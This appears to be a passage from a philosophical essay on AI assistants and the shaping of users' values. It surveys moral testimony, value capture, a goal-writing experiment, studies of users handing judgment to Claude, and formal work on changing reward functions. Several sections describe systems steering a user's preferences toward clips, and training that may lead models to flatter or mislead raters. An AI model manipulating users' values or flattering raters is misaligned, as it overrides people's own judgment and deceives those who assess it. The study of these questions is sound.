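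Delegation is a closer match, but an ordinary delegate is easier to check. Mara can tell if the adviser picks terrible funds, because they both want her to have money when she retires. But the shortcut is supposed to produce results that her present values would reject, so when the assistant does something she dislikes, she can't easily tell whether it has failed or is working as she asked.

Surrender is different again. Mill thought that the law should not enforce a contract to become a slave, because the reason for respecting people's choices is their freedom, and this choice would end it. Mara's request would come close to surrender if she added, "and don't let me stop you," or if she asked for an implant that changed her values. She might keep the right to have the implant removed, but she would be deciding whether to use that right after the implant had made her content.

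The assistant might refuse because it thinks people should work out their values for themselves. If it refuses for Mara's own good, it is behaving like Shiffrin's friend with the shelves, because it is replacing her judgment about how to make up her mind with its own. Mara may have sensible reasons for asking, such as being tired of the question or having watched older colleagues put it off until it was too late to leave.

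Refusing for other reasons needn't be paternalistic. Shiffrin defends courts that decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts. She argues that a court may refuse because it doesn't want to assist exploitation, rather than to protect people from their own bad bargains. Similarly, if what Mara would value depends on which experiences she has first, the assistant could decline because her request has no single answer. Telling her so would be honest and would leave her free to ask for something more definite.

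Soft paternalism suggests how to tell whether Mara's consent is valid, since it lets the assistant check that her request is informed and voluntary. She should know how the forecast could be wrong and which future options she would lose by acting on it. She should make the request when she is rested and confirm it a week later. The request should also be her own idea. If the assistant had spent months praising her as a born teacher, it would have partly produced her consent. The request should say what it covers, such as her money and calendar but not her character. She must also be able to end the arrangement, so the assistant has to tell her what it is doing.

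The assistant should normally ask again before doing anything it can't undo, such as turning down the committee seat. Mara might object that she made the request to avoid that question. If she has met all the other conditions and still says not to ask, it seems only a hard paternalist could insist on asking. Adults may decide by coin toss to resign from good jobs, even if they can never go back. So Mara may let the assistant give up the seat for good, as long as she can dismiss the assistant the next morning.

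## What working out one's own values contributes

Mara may be entitled to ask for the shortcut and still lose something by taking it. If she is told what to value instead of working it out, she may not understand the answer, it may fit her badly, or she may miss the process by which people grow into values they can't yet grasp. Philosophers have developed each of these claims in detail. Unlike the complaint about who decides, all three depend partly on what an assistant could supply in place of her own effort.

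### Understanding the reasons

Hardly anyone would mind if Mara asked a friend whether animals can suffer and simply believed the answer. It seems stranger for her to ask whether eating meat is wrong, accept a yes without reasons, and change her diet. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls a moral claim given without reasons "pure moral testimony". Hills thinks people can gain knowledge by trusting it, but usually not moral understanding, which means grasping why the claim is true.

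Hills describes this understanding as a set of six abilities. Someone might understand, for example, that it is wrong to charge a client for the hours a trainee spent learning the basics because the client got nothing for them. She can then follow another person's explanation of this and explain it in her own words. She can also infer the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict, and do both in a similar case, such as charging two clients for the same flight. People develop these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim, so a friend or a machine usually can't pass them on just by stating the answer.

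Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it lets people judge new cases correctly and do the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to acts rightly, but on her view his action has no moral worth.

Her account is about right and wrong, whereas Mara's choice of career is mostly about what to care about, but the point about new cases still applies. Suppose the assistant tells Mara that she will come to value teaching more than winning cases, and a week later the firm offers her a post running its training programme. If she had worked out what draws her to teaching, she could tell whether the post offers it, but with only the assistant's verdict she has to ask again.

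But people take each other's word for most of what they know. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* describes testimony as a kind of shortcut to knowledge that usually bothers nobody if the speaker is trustworthy and well informed. Hills reports a reply from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who thinks moral testimony looks odd only because of the examples people choose. In those examples, the person asking may be ignorant of something every adult should know or may be trying to avoid responsibility, or the question may be so disputed that nobody is a reliable guide to it. Without these features, Sliwa sees nothing wrong with asking. In a case from Karen Jones, a man named Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it unless it is blatant. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that someone is sexist, even when he can't see why.

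The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that understanding is worth more than knowledge alone, but doubts that people would understand better if they ignored reliable testimony. Hills thinks a virtuous person would seldom rely on moral testimony, but she concedes that some people would judge badly on their own and do better to follow advice.

Her argument still gives Mara grounds to treat the verdict as a clue and look for the reasons behind it. She could do that if an assistant told her its forecast, but one that silently rearranged her affairs would give her neither knowledge nor understanding. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list of abilities can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. If that is right, even a full explanation would leave out something Mara could learn only in a classroom.

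Robert Howell thinks the problem lies in a person's character. Someone who believes on another's word that she should give to the needy may feel no urge to give, and the belief may have little connection to her other beliefs. Hills replies that people can also fail to care about conclusions they reached themselves, and that trusting a reliable adviser may be a first step towards caring. Which happens more often is an empirical question.

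### Values off the rack

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple who went on a European holiday with a friend and wore Fitbits to count their steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they called off dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. He calls this value capture, which happens when someone takes a ready-made version of a value from outside and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to themselves.

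Nguyen's main example, from Mara's profession, is research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into how Americans choose a law school. Schools used to pursue different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or social activism, so applicants often had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal career. Once a magazine began publishing a single ranking, most applicants seemed to want the "best" school and let the ranking define what that meant. Nguyen describes such ready-made values as a shortcut past the slow and often painful work of deciding what to care about.

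Nguyen doesn't think consent solves the problem. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want it to motivate them, but he thinks the value they get from it still fits them badly. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he thinks people find values that suit them by trying a goal, noticing whether it engages or bores them, and adjusting it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he aimed at harder and harder climbs, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs that he could do with delicacy and control, and came home happy.

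A value that comes from a parent, teacher or friend can still fit a person, provided they adapt it. Nguyen's argument therefore counts against Mara adopting an assistant's description of a good life word for word, but not against the assistant introducing her to teaching. The argument also doesn't give special protection to her present aim of becoming a partner. Firms award that standard title on standard criteria, and she may have adopted the aim as uncritically as other students adopted the ranking.

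A personal assistant is very different from a ranking, though. The metrics Nguyen describes fit people badly partly because institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. His example is a lightly fictionalized campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The members chose their own targets, but had to pick things they could count, such as 5 percent more teaching posts. He would have liked to include creativity, but nobody could track it over the years. An assistant that serves only Mara doesn't need such targets. After reading years of her messages, it might describe a value that suits her better than any she would have come up with herself.

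This objection is serious because Nguyen defends working out one's own values as a way to arrive at values that fit better, and he is undecided about whether value capture also undermines autonomy. If the assistant produced a better fit, his argument would be a reason to use it.

The best reply is that fitting a value to a person depends on feedback that doesn't exist until she has lived by that value. The assistant can predict whether Mara would be bored or delighted, but it can check the prediction only against what she says and does. Nguyen's rule is to exercise until he gets a "pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling", which works because he can recognize the feeling. Mara can recognize her own reactions in the same way. But this only makes her better informed than the assistant, and her advantage would shrink as the assistant learned to read her. Nguyen's case against step counters is stronger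 than any he gives against a machine that knows its user well.

### Growing into a value

Ji draws on Agnes Callard's idea of aspiration, which is about values that take work to acquire even when a person wants them. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells her example of two students in a music class, whom he names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade but also wants to love music for its own sake. She can't yet say what she hopes to get from it, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

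Callard thinks Jane acts on a "proleptic reason", which has two sides. One appeals to the person Jane is now, who likes good grades, and the other reflects the values of the person she is trying to become. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) contrasts this with the view that one can work out what a person has reason to do from her current desires. She argues that such reasoning would never arrive at learning to value something new, because that isn't a way of satisfying old desires.

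If she is right, that is a problem for any definition of idealized preferences that starts with a person's present desires and only makes them better informed and more consistent. It is less of a problem for forecasting, because an assistant could predict that Jane will come to love music from what happened to similar students, without deriving that love from anything Jane wants now.

On Callard's view, a forecast still couldn't replace the learning. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she describes how aspirants take classes, find mentors and repeat the same exercises until they get them right, often while only pretending to enjoy them. So her account allows plenty of help. She also told Marshall that she thinks values can't simply be "poured into" someone, but admitted that she hadn't yet found an argument for this. Mele's story of Beth, who wakes up with Ann's devotion to philosophy,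 is a counterexample if such a change is possible. It wouldn't refute Callard's claim that people are responsible for their good values to the extent that they reached them by aspiring, because Beth did nothing to reach hers.

Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier, and he began to enjoy the sense of control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. Ordinary reasons explain every stage, and only the balance between them changed. Jane can also say something about her goal, for example that people she respects value music. Most people only partly grasp what they are pursuing, and philosophers don't usually think this calls for a new theory.

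Katsafanas is probably right about reasons. But he came to love running by running, so his story supports the more modest claim that some values develop through practice. Neither he nor Callard shows that practice is the only way to acquire those values.

Callard's account barely applies to Mara at 34, because she isn't trying to love teaching. It would apply later if she had begun to notice that her trainee's progress mattered more to her than winning, and wanted to find out why. If an assistant then gave her a finished description of her new values, it might end her inquiry too soon, or it might encourage her as a good mentor would. Either way, she would still have to teach to find out what teaching was like, as with any transformative experience.

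### Goals that a model wrote

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people receive goals written for them. They registered their hypotheses in advance and, early in the year, recruited 470 American adults who hadn't yet made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year. One randomly chosen group then read a short guide to "SMART" goals, which are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three of their own. For the other group, the language model GPT-5.2 wrote three such goals based on each person's reflection, and participants retyped them word for word.

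| Average rating | Self-written goals | Model-written goals | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality on the SMART criteria (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Feeling that the goals are one's own (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Personal importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence in achieving the goals (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. A second language model rated the quality of the goals, and human raters who checked 90 of them found a similar gap. Chi and colleagues had expected the model's clearer goals to make people at least as confident of success, but they were less confident. The loss of ownership was also much larger than in earlier research on text ghostwritten by AI, which had found an effect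 size of about 0.21.

Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8 percent said they had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6 percent of those whose goals the model had written. The first group also remembered their goals more accurately, although the model's versions contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

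Chi and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. The sense of ownership accounted for 84 to 108 percent of the differences in attitudes such as commitment and importance, and for 32 percent of the effect on action. A share above 100 percent means that the remaining effect was in the opposite direction. The quality of the goals explained none of the gap in ownership, commitment, importance or confidence.

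The loss of commitment attributed to reduced ownership was largest for people with low self-efficacy, meaning little general confidence in their ability to get things done. It was 1.57 points on the seven-point scale for participants one standard deviation below the average in self-efficacy, and 1.01 points for those one standard deviation above it. Chi and colleagues think less confident people are also the most likely to ask AI for this kind of help.

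It is less clear why people felt that the model's goals weren't theirs. The model had only what they had written about the past year, while people who wrote their own goals could draw on everything they knew about themselves, including plans they had already begun. The model's goals may therefore have suited them less. Answers to the question about importance, which asked whether a goal reflected what the person truly wanted, suggest this. If poor fit was the cause, the experiment supports Nguyen's claim, and a model with more information about people might do better. If people would have disowned even perfectly suited goals, the cause was that they hadn't written the goals themselves, and giving the model more information wouldn't help. Chi and colleagues stress that they measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act, but a poor fit could have lowered both ownership and later action.

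The results are more relevant to Howell's worry that an answer from someone else may not motivate the person who accepts it. They provide little evidence about Hills's claim. The two groups felt about equally clear about what their goals required, but nobody asked them to explain why the goals were worth pursuing.

Goals also differ from values, since someone who ignores a model's plan for three jogs a week may care about her health as much as ever. The experiment doesn't test Callard's claim, because it wasn't designed to give anyone a new value, and two weeks would be a short time to grow into one.

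Chi and colleagues cite two studies in which AI helped people form their own goals instead of writing the goals for them. In one, by Schimpf and colleagues, chatbots offered guidance, suggestions and feedback. The goals improved, but people's commitment and intention to act did not increase. In the other, people with an AI coach for career goals made more progress over two weeks than people with no support, but no more than people who answered a matching written questionnaire. Chi and colleagues mention no loss of motivation in either study, so the loss they measured may occur only when people receive a finished text.

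So if Mara's assistant handed her a complete plan for becoming a teacher, she might well never act on it. An assistant that cared only about the result could avoid this problem by letting her choose the wording, or by using the implant to make the plan feel like hers. A sense of ownership helps predict whether she will act, but it doesn't show that she worked out her own values.

### Handing over the judgment

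Chi and colleagues gave people answers they hadn't asked for, whereas in ordinary use people often ask. Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, but they mostly measured the potential for distortion. They explain this potential using the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about her own health. The doctor could disempower her, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does.

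The scale for value judgments runs from helping users clarify their own values, through mild and moderate grades, to a severe grade in which users hand over moral judgment entirely. A conversation counted as mild if the user occasionally asked for the assistant's opinion but kept the final say. It counted as moderate if the assistant became the judge of right and wrong, for example because the user regularly asked whether they were a good person.

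Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, as did about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up roughly 40 percent of all use, the figure was below 1 percent. The overall rates are therefore low partly because so many people use Claude to write code.

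Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments. Nearly all the users asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and few pushed back on the answer. Many verdicts were about the character of someone who wasn't there to give their side. Sliwa defends relying on moral testimony when the speaker is reliable, but an assistant that has heard only one side of a quarrel may not be. These conversations suggest that many people want the kind of answer that worries Hills, but they don't show that the users ended up understanding less than they would have on their own.

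Evidence of actual harm was rarer than evidence of potential harm. The classifiers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. In the second group, users typically sent a partner, relative or love interest a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it. Some said "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." These regrets are relevant to Nguyen's claim about fit, because the users felt the words didn't suit who they were. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether Claude's drafts made regret more likely.

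The real figures are probably higher, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, and someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so. The classifiers also made mistakes, although more than 95 percent of their grades were within one level of a human rater's. Other assistants may have different effects and different users. A single conversation can't show someone growing into a value over months, so this study doesn't test Callard's claim either. Sharma and colleagues also assume that each person must discover their own values, so counting the conversations that depart from this ideal can't show that the ideal is right.

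Users had rated a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share of these with moderate or severe potential rose over time, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Users' higher approval of such conversations could mean that they like being told what to think, or that they sensibly value a clear answer. But approval was well below average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret. Users who had adopted distorted beliefs still gave above-average ratings, apparently because they hadn't noticed the distortion.

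## What an AI should optimize when preferences change

Developers often train assistants to produce answers that people rate highly. If users still rate an assistant well after it has distorted their beliefs, this training rewards the distortion. More careful ratings wouldn't fully solve this. Even a user who always reported her preferences accurately might have different ones next year, partly because of the assistant. Its developers would still have to decide which preferences it should satisfy.

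*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses this decision mathematically, and proposals from 2026 build on that work.

### A reward function that can change

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual model has one fixed reward function, which gives a number to each thing that happens. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts:

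- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in state θ would give to that step.

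The system's action affects θ′, so the system can change the standard by which the person evaluates it. A change in θ may reflect a change in values, a corrected belief, or poor sleep.

A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, may be the best one by the standards of one θ and terrible by the standards of another. If no policy is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Someone then has to choose how to score a whole course of events. Carroll and colleagues prove that once this choice is made, the problem reduces to the usual kind with a fixed reward function, but the mathematics doesn't help with making the choice.

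### Essays, clips and the violin

Suppose Mara's assistant can influence how she spends a free hour each evening for two months. Left alone, she reads essays. The assistant could show her short video clips instead, and she would come to love them. She now values a month of essays at 6 points and a month of clips at 2. After a month of watching clips, she would value clips at 12 and essays at 1.

One natural rule is to score each month by Mara's standards in that month. Steering her then scores 2 + 12 = 14, and leaving her alone scores 6 + 6 = 12. Under this rule the assistant should steer her, although she would object if asked today. Scoring both months by her standards at the end widens the gap to 24 against 12, because the month of clips she didn't enjoy then scores 12 instead of 2. Scoring both months by her standards at the start gives 4 for steering and 12 for leaving her alone.

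The initial standards seem to give the right answer here. But suppose the assistant encourages her to learn the violin instead of showing her clips, and the numbers stay the same. The first month of scales is worth 2 to her, and after that she loves playing and values it at 12. By her initial standards, the assistant should still leave her with her essays, so the rule that protected her from the clips also blocks a change that many people would welcome.

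Mara might even have told the assistant that she wants to become someone who loves the violin. The model can't directly represent this preference, because her reward function scores what happens in the world, not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that adding preferences about such changes might help represent autonomy and legitimate influence.

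### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what an aligned system should maximize. The table applies them to Mara's two months, assuming she would keep preferring essays if the assistant did nothing.

| Rule | Whose standards count | Steering | Leaving her alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers in each month, for that month | 14 | 12 |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, for both months | 24 | 12 |
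| Initial reward | Hers at the start, for both months | 4 | 12 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had in each month without the assistant | 4 | 12 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers in each month, but the assistant may not change them | Ruled out | 12 |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the current month only | 2 | 6 |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self that the designers choose | 4 or 24 | 12 or 2 |
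| ParetoUD | Those of every self she could become | Ruled out | Allowed |

ParetoUD allows a policy only if every possible self would rate it at least as high as the system doing nothing, and then searches the remaining policies for the best one. Steering fails because Mara's present self would rate it 4, compared with 12 for the system doing nothing.

Since the clips and the violin have the same numbers, each rule treats them alike. Real-time and final reward favour steering Mara towards either one, and most of the others favour leaving her with her essays. Privileged reward could separate the two cases, but only if the designers first decided that Mara would be a better judge after taking up the violin than after coming to love the clips.

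Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two examples. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing some would make him believe them and want more. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she had exercised, she would want the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, yet the two problems are mathematically identical. If there is a right answer in each case, the system can't find it from the reward functions alone.

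Optimizing real-time reward can have worse results when a system plans further ahead. Suppose clips would be worth only 6.1 a month to Mara after the steering, barely more than essays are worth to her now. Steering lowers her reward by 4 points in the first month and raises it by a tenth of a point in every later month, so her total is higher with steering from the forty-second month on. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases with two possible reward functions, a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if the changed person would collect more reward on average in the long run. But a system that considers only the next click has reason to offer clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

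Optimizing initial reward can even push someone away from the preferences it is meant to satisfy. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that scored everything by this ambition would urge him to become a poet and keep him at it, even after he came to hate the life.

Some of these rules resemble how developers already train AI. Recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning count clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Chatbot training often relies on people who compare answers after reading them. This is closer to final reward and may encourage a model to flatter or mislead the people judging it. Carroll and colleagues note that these matches are approximate because real training is messier than the formal model.

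They conclude that all eight rules risk either unwanted influence or so much caution that the system does little or nothing. Their analysis assumes that the system knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change her, so better forecasts wouldn't remove the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage, without a theory, to help friends whose values are changing.

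### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran keep the idea of a changing reward function but add limits on how a system may affect people. In their approach, Constructive Alignment, the system tries to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, while meeting five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, commitments and values.
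- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she is in hindsight.
- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences move from those she would have had under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors affecting her preferences are not expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants.

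Reflective endorsement requires that D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is Mara's preferences at the end, D is her dissatisfaction, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure D. Suppose it is the number of points by which Mara, at the end, would have preferred some other way of spending the two months.

After two months of clips, she rates them at 24 and would not have preferred anything else, so D is 0. D is also 0 after two months of essays. The constraint therefore allows the system to steer her but doesn't require it. However, the system is also trying to improve her well-being, and if it estimates this by adding up her monthly satisfaction, steering scores higher, 14 to 12.

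Judged by the final self, a manipulation that stops halfway scores worse than one that is completed. Suppose the assistant shows Mara clips for a month and then goes back to essays, but she still loves clips. She now rates the two months at 12 + 1 = 13, which is 11 points less than the 24 she would have given two months of clips. A strict limit on dissatisfaction would forbid switching back to essays but allow the full two months of clips. So judging by the final self can give a system that has begun to manipulate someone a reason to continue.

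Bounded influence is meant to prevent large changes of this kind. It compares Mara's expected preferences with those she would have under the baseline, and limits both the distance between them at any one time and the total of these distances over time. If the baseline is leaving her alone, the steering moves the value of clips from 2 to 12 and would break a limit of, say, 5 points. Learning to love the violin would break it too, even if it took ten years. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit at any one time as a limit on speed, but their formula measures how far her preferences have moved from the baseline. A lasting change also adds to the total every month it lasts.

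A different baseline could fix this. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison might be with a human tutor. A good violin teacher might have brought Mara to love the instrument anyway, so an assistant that did the same would hardly move her from that baseline. Choosing baselines this way gives the right answer for both the violin and the clips, but only because someone has already decided that a teacher's influence is a fair standard for the violin and being left alone is a fair standard for the clips. Kanwal and Tran accept that their constraints involve such moral choices. They also admit that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when a person's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, as with the woman who goes hungry for her family.

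The other constraints help less with the clips. Epistemic integrity would stop the assistant from claiming that clips improve the memory, but the assistant can steer her without lying. Inner coherence would allow an implant that changed her wants and values together. A strict coherence constraint could also count against Callard's student Jane, who doesn't yet enjoy the music she wants to love.

### Assistants that hold on to the past

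An assistant can also have too much influence by keeping people as they are. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values. It represents values as points in a space with many dimensions. V is what a person values, M is the assistant's picture of those values, and E is the set of values that best suits current social conditions. Leaving out random changes and the influence of neighbours, the model has two equations:

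- Rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- Rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls a person's values towards its estimate of them with strength α, while her experience of social conditions pulls them towards E with strength w. The assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. Because the estimate is an average of her past values, the assistant always pulls her back towards those past values.

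If conditions change at a steady pace, the person eventually lags behind them by a constant (α + λ)/(λw) time steps. With the model's default w of 0.05, the lag is 20 steps if the assistant has no influence and 40 steps if α and λ are at their defaults of 0.1. Raising α to 0.4 increases the lag to 100 steps, and raising λ to 0.4 as well, so that the assistant updates four times as fast, brings it back to 40.

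People in the model use their assistants less when the assistants misread them, but not when they and their assistants are both out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* calls this a trust trap. In one simulation, after conditions changed suddenly and drastically, a population with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with an α of 0.5 remained poorly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily. Society changes more slowly if institutions also adjust to what most people value. For example, if institutions follow the population as fast as people learn from conditions, society changes at half the pace set by outside forces. An α equal to λ reduces that fraction to a third.

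The simulations show what follows from the assumptions, but they don't measure how strongly real assistants influence people. The model also treats E as the right set of values and defines utility by how well people fit it, so someone who resisted a cruel new norm would count as badly adapted. The paper acknowledges that resisting social change can be morally necessary and doesn't claim that fitting in is good in itself.

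It proposes that an assistant should reduce its influence when a person's values no longer suit her circumstances. This is much milder than steering her, because the assistant only stops reinforcing her old values. But the assistant would still have to know which values suit her circumstances. Before it stopped reinforcing Mara's plan to become a partner, it would have to decide that the plan was out of date, and a shortcut would require the same judgment.

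### Reconsideration or noise

These proposals also need a way to find out what someone's preferences are at a given time. *Moral Change or Noise?* tested how stable such preferences are by repeatedly asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and past drinking and violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, over a period of up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people wouldn't recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

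On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair of patients between 6 and 20 percent of the time. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the changes.

The researchers trained AI models to predict the choices. They compared participants whose answers and apparent decision rules were both steady with those for whom both were unsteady. For a model trained on each person's own answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unsteady group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, it was 5 points higher. Predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

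When someone relies on different characteristics from one session to the next, it is hard to say what an assistant should do, because she may not have formed a view yet or may be considering each hard case afresh. The assistant should probably wait if she hasn't formed a view, but if she is reconsidering each case, it could follow her present judgment and point out the inconsistencies. Her choices look the same either way, because they don't include her reasons. Reversals within a single session are unlikely to be changes in values, so they give a rough idea of how much noise to expect. They can't show whether a particular later change was genuine.

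If Mara's assistant always followed her latest answers, it would therefore act on some of the noise, while keeping to her first answers would make some of it permanent. The study followed members of the public for days and asked about hypothetical patients, whereas a lawyer's change of heart may take years. Those years may contain more real change to detect, but also more bad weeks that could be mistaken for it. *Moral Change or Noise?* recommends collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. For Mara's assistant, this would mean asking her why she has started turning down client dinners before concluding that she cares less about the partnership.

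### The norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for general-purpose assistants. They accept that a system can aim at what a person would prefer if she were better informed, as long as her preferences change only because she is learning about the world or herself. But if her informed preferences change through drift, choice or a transformative experience, the later ones are no more rational than the earlier ones, and better information can't settle which the system should serve.

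They propose that AI systems should instead follow the norms of the role they fill, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They point out that developers already do something like this. When people grade a chatbot's answers, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally would want it. The ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, even though engineers call them preferences.

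Considering roles helps with Mara's evenings because the numbers don't include them. A violin teacher may try to make a pupil love the instrument, since that is part of what the pupil came for. Mara asked her assistant to suggest something for a free hour, which doesn't permit it to try to make her love clips. If she asked it for violin lessons, it would take on some of a teacher's role and could reasonably try to inspire her.

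Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone values, and when their options are hard to compare, it helps them make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It also lets their values change through "normatively acceptable forms of exploration, reflection, volition, or even drift," while avoiding manipulation. This fits Mara's choice between law and teaching well, but the ideal doesn't provide a way to distinguish acceptable change from manipulation. In human roles, people rely largely on shared practice to make this distinction, and they can see that a teacher who drugs his pupils has done wrong without needing a definition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that AI systems can learn such standards from human judgments.

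### Counsel and manipulation

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future brain-like AI, doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely enough for this purpose. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he starts from the ordinary view that if Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, the act comes from Bob's will instead of hers. Byrnes thinks this view treats a person's will as uncaused. But Mara's wants have causes, including her upbringing, her firm and how she slept. The better a system can model those causes, he argues, the less sense it makes to say that one influence respects her will and another undermines it.

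Enoch's account of nudging is a partial answer, because it depends only on which causes matter to a good explanation of a choice. But people still have to judge which explanations are good, and that judgment seems hard to write into a reward function.

Byrnes considers several other ways to draw the line. A system could compare what a person wants with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, proposed penalizing any difference as a stopgap, but admitted that this would discourage even harmless conversations about the history of philosophy. It would also discourage Mara's assistant from describing a teacher's week. Alternatively, the system could check whether it was moving a person towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection, but those conclusions may not be well defined.

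A more attractive idea is that the system should inform people without trying to steer what they end up wanting. Byrnes likes this but thinks it would make the system bad at explaining things. To teach someone a difficult idea, a system has to aim for her to understand it and look for better explanations when she doesn't. Her beliefs and desires are also connected, so changing one affects the other. This is a serious problem for an AI that must persuade people of surprising truths, but less so for Mara's assistant. Its developers could reward it when she can accurately describe a teacher's week, regardless of whether she then wants to teach. Its explanations might still change what she wants, but it would have no reason to choose them for that effect.

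Finally, a system could learn from people's judgments about which influences are good, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. Byrnes says people should ideally make these judgments before they are influenced. He still worries that a system with a strong goal of its own could slowly change what people accept, while counting each step as helpful advice. He makes no claim about how well this approach would work for language models.

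The researcher John Wentworth replied that a precise idea of non-manipulation probably exists. He argues that a general intelligence has to break large problems into smaller ones, and it would get nothing done if the parts working on them kept overwriting each other's goals, so any capable mind must have some way to prevent this. He concedes that his argument doesn't show what that way is. Byrnes answers that human minds don't consist of such separate parts, because someone drying a sweater for a party still has the party in the back of her mind. Even if Wentworth is right, the parts of a mind have fixed tasks, whereas Mara is still working out what she wants. A rule against overwriting goals would protect her aim of becoming a partner, but it wouldn't specify how an assistant may help her reconsider that aim.

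## When other people pay for a slow change of values

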